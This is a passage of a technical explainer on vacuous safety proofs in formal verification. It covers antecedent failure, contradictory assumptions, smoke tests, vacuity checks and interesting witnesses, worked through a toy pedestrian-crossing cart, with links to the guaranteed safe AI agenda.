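# Vacuous safety proofs and how to check for them

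## What a safety proof says, and how it can succeed for the wrong reason

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a written requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs and security holes. Some AI safety researchers hope to extend it to AI systems. A proof would cover every case, not just the ones someone thought to test. It would show that the system never causes a defined kind of harm, or causes it with no more than a stated probability.

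A safety proof is about a mathematical model of the world, and the model may be wrong in a way that makes the proof easier. If a model of a street leaves out pedestrians, for example, then every driver in it is provably harmless to them. This is a vacuous pass, meaning a correct proof that succeeds for a reason unrelated to the system behaving safely. Hardware engineers were writing about the problem by the 1990s, and most of the known checks for it come from model checking (their main automated method) and program verification.

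### Vacuous truth

"Every dog in this flat has had its rabies jab" is true of a flat with no dogs, because there is no unvaccinated dog there to refute it. "Every dog in this flat has rabies" is true of the same flat for the same reason, so the two statements don't contradict each other. Logicians call such statements vacuously true.

Conditionals work the same way. In logic, "if A then B" (written A → B) is false only when A holds and B does not. If A never holds, the conditional is true whatever B is. Safety requirements very often have this form, where A is a danger and B is the required response.

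Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel, in *Finding Environment Guarantees*, give an example from traffic lights. Cars arriving at a junction trip a sensor, and the requirement on the controller is that whenever a car trips the sensor, the right light eventually turns green. Now suppose that a bug in the model keeps the sensor permanently off. The requirement then holds for every possible controller, including one that never shows green at all. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) credits Beatty and Bryant, writing in 1994, with the original name for this, antecedent failure. (The antecedent is the "if" part of a conditional.)

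A model checker is a program that decides automatically whether a model meets a requirement. If the model fails, the checker supplies a counterexample, which is a run of the system that ends in a violation. If the model passes, most tools supply nothing further, as Kupferman (2006) pointed out in *Sanity checks in formal verification*. The output therefore doesn't show whether the proof succeeded for the wrong reason, and the user has no particular reason to look again.

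*Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that vacuity detection has since become a standard step in commercial model checkers, but finds no equivalent in agent harnesses, the software that runs AI agents and checks their work. In a harness, a hand-written check, such as a test suite that must pass, takes the place of the specification. If the check never tests what it was meant to test, it still passes and nobody notices.

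### The parts of a safety proof

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The output is yes or no. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the claim in one line:

E, M ⊨ P

A safety proof shows that system M satisfies property P in environment E. The description of E is a premise that the verifier takes as given, so the proof can be valid even if that description is false.

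Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, built a research agenda on this scheme. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. Model-checking papers call it the environment.
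- The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, either absolutely or up to a stated probability.
- The verifier is the program or procedure that proves that the AI system meets the specification in the world model.

The thing under test is the policy, the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions. (Model-checking papers call it the component or the controller.)

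A safety proof needs a world model because harm is an outcome in the world. Without one, a verifier can only check relations between a system's inputs and outputs. A chatbot's output is text, and whether its advice hurts anyone depends on facts about bodies, medicines and people that are not in the text.

The definition sets three conditions. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof certificate or a bound on a probability. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", conservatively overapproximate them, which means including too much rather than too little.

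An appendix to the paper gives a more mathematical version:

- A policy π takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
- A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation.
- A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model.
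- A verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the answer lies in some permissible set, for instance "at least 0.999".

The world model returns a set of distributions rather than a single one because some things, such as human behaviour, have no trustworthy probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of a human being that is both accurate and readable. They suggest that the world model could instead list a class of things a person might do, and that the verifier should then check the specification against all of them.

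The mathematical version puts no condition on how m relates to reality, so any policy can qualify if somebody pairs it with a sufficiently harmless world model. Only the condition about covering all relevant effects rules this out, and the verifier cannot establish that condition because it concerns how the model relates to the world. In response, the paper asks for world models that people can audit, or monitor while the system runs. It also argues that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, but explicit assumptions help only if somebody examines them.

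### The crossing example

A cart stands before a pedestrian crossing and checks it at most five times. Each time, it detects without error whether a person is on the crossing, then chooses Go or Wait. Choosing Go ends the run. After five Waits, the cart halts permanently. Only choosing Go while a person is on the crossing counts as harm.

Three world models differ only in how often a person is there:

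- In the full model, a person is present at each look with probability 0.1, independently of the other looks. For the purposes of the example, this is how the real crossing behaves.
- In the empty-crossing model, a person is never present.
- In the understated model, a person is present at each look with probability 0.0001, again independently.

There are also three policies. The careful policy chooses Go at the first look that shows a clear crossing. The reckless policy chooses Go at the first look, whatever is there. The worst-case policy waits until a look shows a person and then chooses Go.

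The probability of harm in each combination is easy to work out:

| Policy | Full model | Understated model | Empty-crossing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reckless | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Worst-case | 0.40951 | about 0.0005 | 0 |

The worst-case policy does harm unless the crossing is clear at all five looks. In the full model, the crossing is clear all five times with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59049, so the probability of harm is 0.40951. No policy can do worse, because harm can occur only if a person is there at one of the five looks.

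Under the specification "never harm", only the careful policy passes in the full model. In the empty-crossing model, the careful and reckless policies both pass, and so does the worst-case policy, which is designed to drive at people. All three proofs are correct, and the verifier returns the same "yes" for each. If ψ is the probability that a run contains no harm, the reckless policy has ψ = 1 in the empty-crossing model, so it meets the mathematical definition of a guaranteed safe system.

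Dalrymple and colleagues give a way to account for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the specification for a run of n steps. Then the specification should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The empty-crossing model is wrong at each look with probability 0.1, so the bound for five looks is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The worst-case policy on the real crossing is safe with exactly this probability, so the bound is as tight as possible. But calculating it requires already knowing that ε is 0.1. A modeller who believes that ε is 0.0001 will calculate a safety of 0.9995 for the same three policies.

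### Notation for runs

Model checkers work with states and transitions. A state is a snapshot of everything in the model at one moment, and a transition is a permitted step from one state to the next. A run is a path along transitions from the starting state. The crossing example has one starting state, ten states for the five looks (each either clear or with a person) and three end states (crossed, harm and halted). Runs in this logic never end, so each end state has a transition back to itself.

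Requirements about runs need a few symbols. They come from computation tree logic, usually shortened to CTL, and Nejati, Gurfinkel and Chechik, in *Stuttering Abstraction for Model Checking*, give their meanings along these lines:

- AG p: on every run, p always holds.
- AX p: p holds in every possible next state.
- EF p: on at least one run, p holds at some point.

The arrow → is the "if … then" already described, and ¬ means "not". "Never harm" is therefore AG ¬harm.

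The same demand can be written as a danger and a response, AG (person → AX ¬harm), which means that whenever a person is on the crossing, no possible next state is a harm state. In this example the two formulas always get the same answer, because the harm state can only be reached from a look that shows a person. Both pass in the empty-crossing model, but the second does so by antecedent failure, since its trigger, "person", never occurs there. The formula EF person checks whether a person can ever be on the crossing, and it is false in the empty-crossing model and true in the other two.

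These formulas depend only on which transitions exist, so a transition with probability 0.0001 counts as much as one with probability 0.1. The full model and the understated model therefore give identical answers to AG ¬harm, and the reckless policy fails in both. The understatement matters when the specification allows a small probability of harm. If the limit is 0.001, all three policies pass in the understated model, while the careful policy is still the only one that passes in the full model.

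### Why leaving behaviour out makes a proof easier

AG ¬harm is a claim about every run. Deleting runs from the model can never make such a claim false, and may well make it true. At each of the five looks the crossing is either clear or occupied, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns. The full model allows all 32. The empty-crossing model allows only the pattern in which the crossing is clear at every look, which the real crossing produces 59% of the time. A proof in the empty-crossing model covers only those cases. A model with no runs satisfies every requirement that begins with "on every run", just as any claim about all the dogs in a flat is true if the flat has no dogs.

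The opposite policy is to use an overapproximation, a model that allows every real behaviour and possibly more. If none of its runs contains harm, no real run does either. Nejati and colleagues state that a requirement about all runs is true of the real system if it is true in an overapproximation, and false of the real system if it is false in an underapproximation, which allows only some of the real behaviours. A harmful run in an underapproximation is therefore a real harmful run, but a pass proves nothing about the runs the model lacks. For claims that some run exists, such as EF person, the rule reverses, and a pass in an overapproximation may rest on a run that could never happen in the real system.

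The standard method for showing that one model overapproximates another is simulation, which Pichon-Pharabod describes in the Cambridge lecture course *Hoare logic and Model checking*. It requires pairing the states of the two models so that paired states agree on the facts that matter and every starting state of the detailed model has a partner. Whenever the detailed model can take a step, the abstract model must also be able to take a matching step from the paired state. With the same policy in both, the full model simulates the empty-crossing model, since it can match every clear look with a clear look. The empty-crossing model does not simulate the full model, because the full model can step to a look that shows a person and the empty-crossing model has no state to pair with it.

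This method works with the full model but not with a real street, which does not come as a list of states. Pichon-Pharabod acknowledges this gap and reminds students that modelling also involves judicious underapproximation, which requires knowledge of the domain.

Generous models can also mislead, because they may produce counterexamples that could not happen in reality. Suppose an engineer adds to the crossing example the possibility that a person steps out after the cart has looked and before it moves. The careful policy now fails. If the real crossing has a barrier that prevents this, the counterexample is spurious, an artefact of the added behaviour. If there is no barrier, the counterexample is a real danger that all three original models left out. The verifier's output is the same in both cases, so someone has to inspect the crossing to find out which applies.

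This takes little work for a toy example. For an autonomous car in rush-hour traffic, however, Seshia and colleagues say it may be impossible even to list the variables a model would need. They expect overapproximate models there to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. This is presumably why the definition of guaranteed safe AI asks for overapproximation only "if feasible".

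Verification also pushes modellers to add assumptions but not to remove them. A missing assumption makes the proof fail, and the natural repair is to add it ("nobody steps out after the look") and run the verifier again. An excess assumption causes no such failure. *A Usage-Aware Sequent Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2023) describes how people modelling systems that mix physical motion with computer control specify more than they intended, without noticing, and end up with overconstrained models whose guarantees are weak or vacuous. "Overconstrained" here means that the assumptions rule out behaviour the modeller meant to allow.

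### Six causes of a vacuous pass

Most vacuous passes have one of the following causes, and a small change to the crossing example can produce each of them.

- The model has no behaviours at all, because its assumptions contradict one another (the crossing is always clear, and a person is on it at the third look).
- The trigger of the requirement never fires, like "person" in the empty-crossing model.
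- No policy can reach harm in the world model, so that even the worst-case policy passes.
- The harm predicate is false by definition, for instance because somebody wrote it as "Go and Wait at the same look".
- The world model gives harm a negligible probability, as the understated model does.
- The policy breaks an assumption of its own proof: the proof covers only runs in which the cart's warning bell rings, and the policy switches the bell off before it goes.

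Several of these problems have long been known in model checking. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* mentions specifications that are true of any system, antecedent failure, and constraints that nothing can satisfy. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* lists checking whether a specification is true in every case, or in none, as one of the obvious quality checks.

Chechik and colleagues call a property an "environment guarantee" if it holds in the world model under any policy. In automated driving, for example, a controller that never brakes is provably safe if the obstacles in the model always move out of the way in time. In *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) studied two modelling errors that can lead to a proof that a faulty controller is safe, an outcome they called potentially catastrophic in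 practice.

The causes can overlap and are easy to confuse. In the empty-crossing model, AG ¬harm passes as an environment guarantee, but the formula contains no "if", so a search for triggers that never fire would find nothing wrong with it. Chechik and colleagues describe a variant of the traffic light example in which the sensor works only after the controller has set a certain flag, and the controller never sets it. The trigger still never fires, so the requirement passes vacuously, but here the model of the junction may be sound, and a different controller could violate the requirement in it.

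## Check that the assumptions can all be true together

If the assumptions of a safety proof contradict one another, every conclusion follows from them. Let P be "a person is on the crossing at the third look", and let Q be any statement at all:

1. P (an assumption)
2. ¬P (another assumption)
3. P or Q (from line 1, because an "or" needs only one true side)
4. Q (from lines 2 and 3, because line 2 rules out P)

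Q might be "the reckless policy never does harm". The same four lines also prove that the reckless policy always does harm, but nobody uses the verifier to check that claim.

We can reproduce this in the crossing example. The full model has 32 patterns, each fixed in advance whether or not the cart stays for all five looks. Suppose we assume both that the crossing is clear at every look and that a person is on it at the third look. The first assumption allows one pattern and the second allows 16, but no pattern satisfies both. The model then has no runs left, so both the reckless policy and the worst-case policy pass "never harm".

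Few people would write those two assumptions side by side. According to Certora's *Checking Specifications*, vacuity often comes from a combination of requirements rather than a single one. (Certora makes a verifier for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain.) Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* gives the example of a rule that makes a deposit, transfers money to someone with an empty account, and asserts that this person's balance is now positive. But the rule uses the same transaction details for both steps, and the deposit fails without a payment while the transfer fails with one. No run can complete both steps, so the rule passes whatever the contract does.

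### Ask for an example run

The simplest check is to ask a solver for an example. A solver is a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true. The modeller gives it the assumptions, leaves out the safety specification, and asks for any one run. There are three possible answers:

- "Satisfiable" means that such a run exists. The solver can often supply it, so the modeller can read it.
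- "Unsatisfiable" means that no run satisfies all the assumptions, so they contradict one another.
- "Unknown" means that the solver could not decide, or ran out of time or memory.

The modeller then asks for a run that reaches each point where the proof has an assertion. In the crossing example, the modeller would ask for a run in which a person appears, written as the formula EF person.

Alloy, a language for describing a system by listing constraints on it, has a "run" command that searches for examples in this way. Alloy's *Overconstraint* recommends using the command to spot overconstrained models. In the extreme case, the constraints rule out every example, so the tool finds no counterexample to any claim and gives the same result as a successful check.

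Milder overconstraint rules out only the examples that would have revealed a fault. According to the same page, no tool detects this directly, although Alloy can help narrow down which constraints to inspect, and most modellers find that it takes up the most time when debugging a model. The opposite mistake, allowing too much, is less serious and much easier to find.

### Smoke tests

Program verifiers usually check for contradictory assumptions with a smoke test, which inserts "assert false" at some point in the program and tries to prove it. Since "false" is never true, the proof can succeed only if no run allowed by the assumptions reaches that point. Debian's *boogie(1)*, the manual page for the verifier Boogie, lists an option that tries this in several places in a program.

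*No Smoke without Fire* (Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues, 2024) describes the smoke tests in Frama-C/WP, a verifier for C programs. In one example, a function returns its input unchanged. Its specification requires the input to be both below zero and above zero, and the result to be 42. Frama-C proves this without a warning. With smoke tests switched on, it also proves "false" at the start of the function and prints a warning.

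The contradiction in a second example is harder to spot. An external function is specified to add one to a number in memory, and also to change nothing in memory. Frama-C doesn't have the function's code, so it has to assume the specification is correct. Any claim about the code after a call to the function then becomes provable.

A verifier normally assumes each assertion when it checks the code that follows. Assuming the inserted "false" would create the contradiction that the test is meant to detect, so Frama-C tries to prove the statement and then discards it. To save time, it tests only the start of each function and loop, the code after each call, and each branch of an "if". It can skip the later lines in a plain sequence of assignments because they are reachable whenever the first line is.

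The verification platform Why3 starts from goals it has already proved. In "top" mode, it sends the negation of each goal to the same prover with the same time limit. If the prover proves that too, the assumptions are contradictory. In "deep" mode, Why3 also adds the goal's own "if" conditions to the assumptions, so it warns when those conditions can never hold. The warning doesn't always indicate a mistake, since some programs contain paths that no run can take.

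Smoke tests are better at finding contradictions than at ruling them out. A proof of "false" is conclusive, but a failure to find one may only mean that the prover stopped too soon. Blanchard and colleagues report on a virtual machine for smart cards, with over 7,000 lines of C and more than 30,000 lines of specification. Frama-C generated 2,350 smoke tests, which added about 20 minutes to a proof that took over four hours. With a time limit of two seconds per test, it proved "false" at 37 points, all in code that the project's assumptions had made unreachable for good reasons. With a one-second limit it missed five of these, and with a ten-second limit it found no more.

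The extensive testing found no mistakes in the final specification, but it had also guided the engineers earlier in the project, when they were still adding assumptions. The tests also exposed errors in the verifier, especially in its standard library, which contained many axioms (statements that a prover accepts without proof). The developers responded by replacing most of these axioms with proved statements.

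When a solver can supply an actual run, this is better evidence than an unproved "false", because it shows that the point is reachable.

### Certora's sanity checks

By default, as Certora's *Vacuity* explains, the company's verifier marks a rule with contradictory requirements as verified. The user has to switch on a separate set of checks:

- The vacuity check is a smoke test at the end of each rule.
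- The tautology check removes the rule's preconditions and tests whether the assertion is still always true. In one of Certora's examples, a rule should compare a balance before and after a transfer, but by mistake it compares the balance after the transfer with itself.
- The trivial-invariant check looks at invariants, which are properties that should hold in every state the system can reach. It flags any that hold in unreachable states as well, such as "x² is at least 0".

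The tautology check catches errors that the vacuity check misses. Suppose somebody defines harm in the crossing example as the cart choosing both Go and Wait at the same look. The assumptions are consistent and people appear on the crossing, so a smoke test finds nothing wrong. But the cart makes only one choice per look, so "never harm" stays true even after the modeller deletes every assumption about pedestrians.

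A more advanced setting also flags redundant requirements and "if A then B" assertions in which A is never true. Certora recommends starting with the basic setting, which runs only the vacuity and trivial-invariant checks, because the advanced one can flag rules that aren't wrong.

### Global and local contradictions

A global contradiction removes every run from the model, while a local one removes only some runs, which may be the ones where something could go wrong.

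In the crossing example, two plausible assumptions about the sensor can produce a local contradiction. One engineer assumes that the sensor reads "person" at every look when a person is on the crossing. Another wants to model a delay, and assumes that the sensor reads "person" only if somebody was there at the previous look. The two assumptions are compatible as long as the crossing stays clear. At the first look when a person appears, though, the sensor must read "person" under the first assumption and cannot under the second, because nobody was there at the previous look. Together the assumptions remove 31 of the 32 patterns and leave only the empty-crossing model, in which all three policies pass.

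If the modeller now asks for any run at all, the solver returns one in which the crossing is clear, the cart goes and nobody is hurt. This shows that the assumptions can all be true together, but nobody is hurt only because the assumptions exclude the dangerous runs. If the modeller asks for a run with a person in it, the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

Tomb (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, gives an example from Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A search function promises to return a position between two given positions. This is fine until a program passes it two adjacent positions, which have nothing between them. Dafny then proves an obviously false assertion after the call. (Tomb's remedy is to track which parts of the program a proof uses.)

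Selvaraj and colleagues found a similar problem in a model of automated driving. A car must stop before it reaches an obstacle. One component requests an acceleration, and a safety controller overrides the request if it looks dangerous. The safety controller is faulty, because it tests only whether the car could pass the obstacle before the next check, and not whether the car could still stop afterwards. But the model contains two helpful assumptions:

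- An obstacle is never closer than the car's braking distance.
- The requested acceleration never takes the car further than its braking distance before the next check.

With these in place, the theorem prover KeYmaera X proves the faulty controller safe. Selvaraj and colleagues point out that looking for one run that meets the requirement does not expose the problem, because such a run exists.

The car never moves in any run of this model. It starts at rest, where its braking distance is zero, so the second assumption prevents it from pulling away. The modeller could discover this by asking for a run in which the car moves. If the modeller then started the car at speed, the car would drive and the safety controller would intervene in some runs, so requests for examples would reveal no problem. The controller would still be untested, because the two assumptions alone keep the car short of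 the obstacle.

### Runs that get stuck

A model can also lose runs that reach a deadlock, a state with no outgoing transitions. Runs in CTL never end, so no run includes a deadlocked state. Suppose the modeller writes transitions for every look that shows a clear crossing but forgets those for looks that show a person. The requirement AG (person → AX ¬harm) then passes for every policy, because any run that meets a person gets stuck and is not counted.

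A tool that only lists reachable states may list the look with the person even if no run continues past it, so the modeller should ask for a run that does. In tools that allow deadlocks, the modeller can find them with the formula EF AX false, because AX false ("false holds in every next state") is true only of a state with no next state.

In ordinary programs, an endless loop has much the same effect. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a function that should return 0 but whose only return statement returns 42. When the input is positive, the function enters an endless loop before it reaches that statement. The function's specification also allows the input 0.

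If the specification allowed only positive inputs, no run would reach the return statement, so a verifier that does not check whether programs finish would accept the claim that the result is 0. A smoke test placed after the loop would show that the return statement is unreachable.

A similar problem occurs in hybrid-system models, which combine a control program with differential equations for physical motion. Each equation has a constraint on where it applies, and motion may continue only while that constraint holds. *A Usage-Aware Sequent Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* points out that a safety proof is vacuous if safety already follows from these constraints, because they describe the physics and not what the controller does.

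*Events & Responses*, a set of lecture slides by Platzer, uses the example of a ping-pong ball that must stay between heights 0 and 5. The ball bounces off the ground, and a paddle hits it back down if a check finds it between heights 4 and 5. At first the proof fails, because the ball can fly past the paddle between checks. Adding the constraint "height at most 5" to the equation of motion makes the proof succeed, but only because the ball can no longer rise above 5 in the model. Platzer objects that such "correctness statements only hold in that other universe". A tighter constraint, "height between 4 and 5", is even worse, since a ball that starts below 4 cannot move.

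Asking the solver for an example run helps here only if the modeller also requires time to pass. Otherwise, the solver could return a run in which the ball never moves, because a motion in this logic may last zero seconds.

Platzer's next attempt adds a second copy of the equation for heights above 5. The ball still cannot get past 5, because the two regions share no point and the ball cannot move continuously from one to the other. Changing the second region to "5 or above" joins them. The proof then fails again, this time because of a real fault in the controller. The paddle can hit the ball twice in a row, and the second hit sends it back up. Once the paddle hits the ball only when it is not falling, the proof succeeds in a model that does not itself prevent the ball from flying too high.

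## Check that every part of the specification matters

A proof can succeed without using part of the requirement, even if the model has many runs and reaches every state the modeller asked about. Suppose the requirement is that whenever a person is on the crossing, the cart does not go. If nobody ever steps onto the crossing in the model, the modeller could replace "the cart does not go" with "the cart flies", and the verifier would still return "yes". In vacuity checking, the modeller replaces one part of the requirement with something harder to satisfy, runs the verifier again, and treats a second "yes" as a warning.

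### From antecedent failure to a general definition

The term "antecedent failure" comes from chip verification. *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology* (Beatty and Bryant, 1994) checked an existing 16-bit processor circuit against a high-level description of what it should do.

Part of a requirement can have no effect on the proof even when the trigger fires. Suppose the requirement is that whenever a person is on the crossing, the cart waits or rings its bell. If the cart rings its bell every time it looks, it passes even if it never waits for anyone, so the word "waits" has no effect.

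Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, who worked at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, published a general theory in 1997 and a fuller version in 2001. Write φ for a requirement, ψ for one part of it, and φ[ψ ← ψ′] for the same requirement with ψ′ in place of ψ. The theory rests on two definitions:

- ψ affects φ in a model if there is some ψ′ for which the verifier gives different answers to φ and φ[ψ ← ψ′].
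- φ passes vacuously in a model if it passes and at least one part of it does not affect it.

In the bell example, "waits" does not affect the requirement, since any formula could replace it. Antecedent failure also fits the definition, because if p never holds, q does not affect AG (p → q).

### Why one replacement is enough

Nobody could apply this definition directly, because there are infinitely many formulas to try in place of ψ. Beer and colleagues showed that testing a single replacement is enough if ψ occurs only once in the requirement.

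The argument depends on polarity. A part has positive polarity if it is under an even number of negations (including none), and negative polarity if the number is odd. The "if" side of a conditional counts as being under one negation, because A → B means the same as "¬A or B". In AG (person → ¬go), "person" is negative because it is on the "if" side, and "go" is negative because of the ¬ in front of it.

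Making a positive part true in fewer states can make the requirement harder to meet, but never easier. The strictest replacement is therefore "false", which holds in no state. For a negative part the effect is reversed, so the strictest replacement is "true".

To tell whether a part of the requirement affects the result, it is enough to run the verifier once with that part replaced by whatever makes the requirement hardest to satisfy. If the requirement still passes, it would also pass with any other replacement, because none makes it harder to satisfy, so the part does not affect the result. If the requirement fails, the replacement has changed the result, so the part does affect it.

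Testing only the smallest parts is also enough. Changing something inside ψ is one way of changing ψ, so if no change to ψ makes a difference, no change inside it does either. Therefore, if every smallest part matters, every larger part does too.

This gives a short algorithm:

1. Check the requirement. If it fails, the verifier supplies an ordinary counterexample and there is nothing more to do.
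2. Replace one of the smallest parts with "false" if it is positive and "true" if it is negative.
3. Check the new requirement in the same model.
4. If it passes, report a vacuous pass and name the part. If it fails, save the counterexample, which will be useful later.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other smallest parts.

The IBM version tested only one part of each requirement. It worked on a restricted class of formulas, in which each requirement has a single smallest "interesting" part, usually the required response. The test took little computation because it needed only one extra check per requirement, and the altered formula was often trivial. In 1999, Kupferman and Vardi extended the theory to a much larger logic and to every part of the formula. Checking each altered requirement separately then takes more computation, because a formula with twice as many symbols needs about twice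 as many checks, each on a formula twice as long.

### How often the check finds something

*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* quotes Beer and colleagues as reporting that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They said that these passes always indicated a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. They also reported that engineers found problems in about 10% of the remaining requirements by reading an example run of the kind described below.

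These figures summarise one laboratory's experience with first runs, when models are roughest. Beer and colleagues could say "always" partly because they restricted the check, deliberately leaving out some parts of the formula where they thought warnings would be uninteresting.

Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, tested whether a more thorough check is worthwhile. They replaced each smallest part, in turn, of 588 requirements on 88 models. Of the 470 requirements that passed, 100 (about 21%) passed vacuously. The IBM method found 34 vacuous passes in the same collection, partly because it could handle only 411 of the 588 requirements.

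The restricted check can miss vacuity in one of their models, a circuit that multiplies floating-point numbers in three clock cycles. Many of the circuit's requirements have the form "if p holds now, q holds three cycles later". The IBM method replaces q with "false", which turns the requirement into AG ¬p. This formula fails because p holds in the first cycle, so the method gives no warning.

The thorough check gave a very different picture, especially for a requirement that if a multiplication starts with two valid inputs, the output is valid. ("Valid" excludes certain very small numbers that the circuit does not handle.) Of 24 replacements, 20 passed. When Purandare and Somenzi looked into them, they found that:

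- the model of the environment never assigned a value to the input that starts a multiplication;
- an overflow could corrupt the top bit of the exponent;
- the output was valid in every reachable state, so the condition about the inputs was superfluous.

They found the first two problems, both errors, only by replacing individual symbols. Testing the response as a whole had shown nothing wrong.

They also made the thorough check faster. A model checker for this logic works upwards from the smallest parts of a formula, calculating the set of states in which each part is true. Polarity determines whether the set for the original part contains the set for its altered version, or the reverse. The result for one therefore shortens the calculation for the other, and a single pass can check the requirement and all its altered versions together. In most of the experiments, this took about as long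 as plain model checking.

Given these costs, the recommendation of Gurfinkel and Chechik (2004), in *How Vacuous is Vacuous?*, seems reasonable: vacuity detection should accompany every model-checking run.

### Interesting witnesses

When the altered requirement fails, its counterexample shows a case where the original requirement applies and is met. For example, the careful policy in the full model satisfies the requirement AG (person → ¬go). Replacing "go" with "true" gives AG ¬person, which the model checker refutes with a run in which a person appears. The original requirement holds on every run, so the cart must wait when the person appears. Beer and colleagues called such a run an interesting witness.

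It might seem simpler to ask the verifier to prove the negation of the requirement and read the counterexample. This doesn't work, for a reason that depends on how one reads the negation:

- If the negation is "every run breaks the requirement", any run that obeys the requirement refutes it. The tool may return a run in which the crossing is clear and the cart goes straight away, which tells the reader nothing about what the cart does when it meets a person.
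- In CTL, the negation is "some run reaches a look with a person at which the cart goes", or EF (person ∧ go), where ∧ means "and". This is false in the model, but no single run can show that it is false, so there is no run to print.

Each part of the requirement has its own witness. Replacing "person" with "true" gives AG ¬go, and the counterexample to this is a run in which the cart goes. Together, the two witnesses show that people appear and that the cart sometimes moves. A cart with a flat battery would produce only the witness in which a person appears.

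Someone has to read the witness and check that the trigger arises as it would in reality. If the person is on the crossing in the first state and never moves, the model may contain no way for people to step onto it. The response should also come from the policy. If a locked brake holds the cart still at that look, the requirement holds, but not because of anything the policy did. When the requirement allows a delay, the reader should check that the response is to this trigger and not an earlier one. The rest of the run should look normal too, since an impossible sensor reading or a clock that never advances is a fault in the model even if it doesn't affect the requirement.

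Model checkers often end a counterexample to an "always" claim as soon as the violation occurs. The witness for "person" may therefore stop at the first look that shows a person, before the cart has done anything informative. The modeller can learn more by asking for a run in which a person appears and the cart later crosses.

An interesting witness is only one run. Suppose that people can appear in the model at the first look but never afterwards. The careful policy passes, AG ¬person fails, and the witness looks sensible. This model allows only two of the 32 patterns, so a policy that waits at the first look and then drives off blindly at the second would also pass without a warning. In *Parameterized Vacuity*, Samer and Veith (2004) make the related criticism that the standard definition describes only extreme cases of vacuity.

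### The crossing example, and harm as a single symbol

To apply the check to the crossing example, label each look at which the policy chooses Go with the symbol "go". The requirement AG (person → ¬go) then has two smallest parts, and the check replaces each of them with "true". The reckless and worst-case policies fail the requirement in the full model, which leaves four cases:

| Model and policy | AG ¬person | AG ¬go | Result of the check |
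|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-crossing, careful | holds | fails | vacuous |
| Empty-crossing, reckless | holds | fails | vacuous |
| Empty-crossing, worst-case | holds | holds | vacuous |
| Full, careful | fails | fails | not vacuous |

The check correctly flags all three proofs in the empty-crossing model as vacuous, because no person ever appears in that model (AG ¬person), and accepts the one genuine proof in the full model.

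The worst-case policy gets two warnings because it waits for a person who never comes, so the cart never goes. The modeller can replace "person" with "true" or "go" with "true", but not both, since that would give AG false. Gurfinkel and Chechik developed a method that finds all the largest parts of a formula that make no difference and works out which of them the modeller could replace at the same time.

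The requirement can also be written as AG ¬harm, where "harm" is the label of the harm state. The cart reaches this state exactly when it goes while a person is on the crossing, so the verifier always gives the same answer for AG ¬harm and AG (person → ¬go). But "harm" is now the only smallest part. It is negative, so the check replaces it with "true" and gets AG ¬true, or AG false, which fails in any model that has a run because "false" would have to hold in every reachable state. The check therefore reports that AG ¬harm passes non-vacuously in the empty-crossing model, even though harm is impossible there.

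This happens with any requirement of the form AG ¬p in which p is a single symbol. The check never gives a warning, whatever the model and the policy. Its counterexample doesn't help either, because every run violates AG false, including one in which nothing happens. Many safety specifications have this form ("no collision", "no leak", "no overdose"), so a clean result from a vacuity checker may mean very little for them.

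The modeller can restore the warning by replacing "harm" with its definition, "person ∧ go", so that the requirement becomes AG ¬(person ∧ go). Replacing "go" with "true" then gives AG ¬person, which holds in the empty-crossing model, so the check flags the proof.

Writing out the definition does not always help. Suppose we add a gate that locks the cart whenever a person is on the crossing, and label a look with "go" only if the cart actually moves. Under the careful policy, people appear at some looks and the cart moves at others, so AG ¬person and AG ¬go both fail and the check detects no problem. But the gate prevents harm under every policy. To discover this, the modeller has to vary the policy while keeping the specification fixed. The next section uses this method to look for environment guarantees.

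### When a symbol occurs more than once

The argument for a single replacement assumed that the part occurs only once. The mistaken definition of harm as both Go and Wait at the same look breaks this assumption. With Wait written as "not Go", the requirement is AG ¬(go ∧ ¬go), in which go occurs twice, and it is true of any cart.

Testing the two occurrences of "go" separately does not reveal the mistake. The left one is negative, and replacing it with "true" gives AG go. The right one is under two negations, so it is positive, and replacing it with "false" gives AG ¬go. The careful policy in the full model fails both, since its cart goes at some looks and waits at others. Both occurrences therefore appear to matter under this check, even though the requirement forbids nothing.

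The obvious remedy is to replace both occurrences together. With "true" in both places, the formula still holds, and it also holds with "false" in both. This exposes the mistake, but the same method gives false warnings elsewhere. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* discusses a formula that, for the crossing, would read

AG (AX person ∨ AX ¬person)

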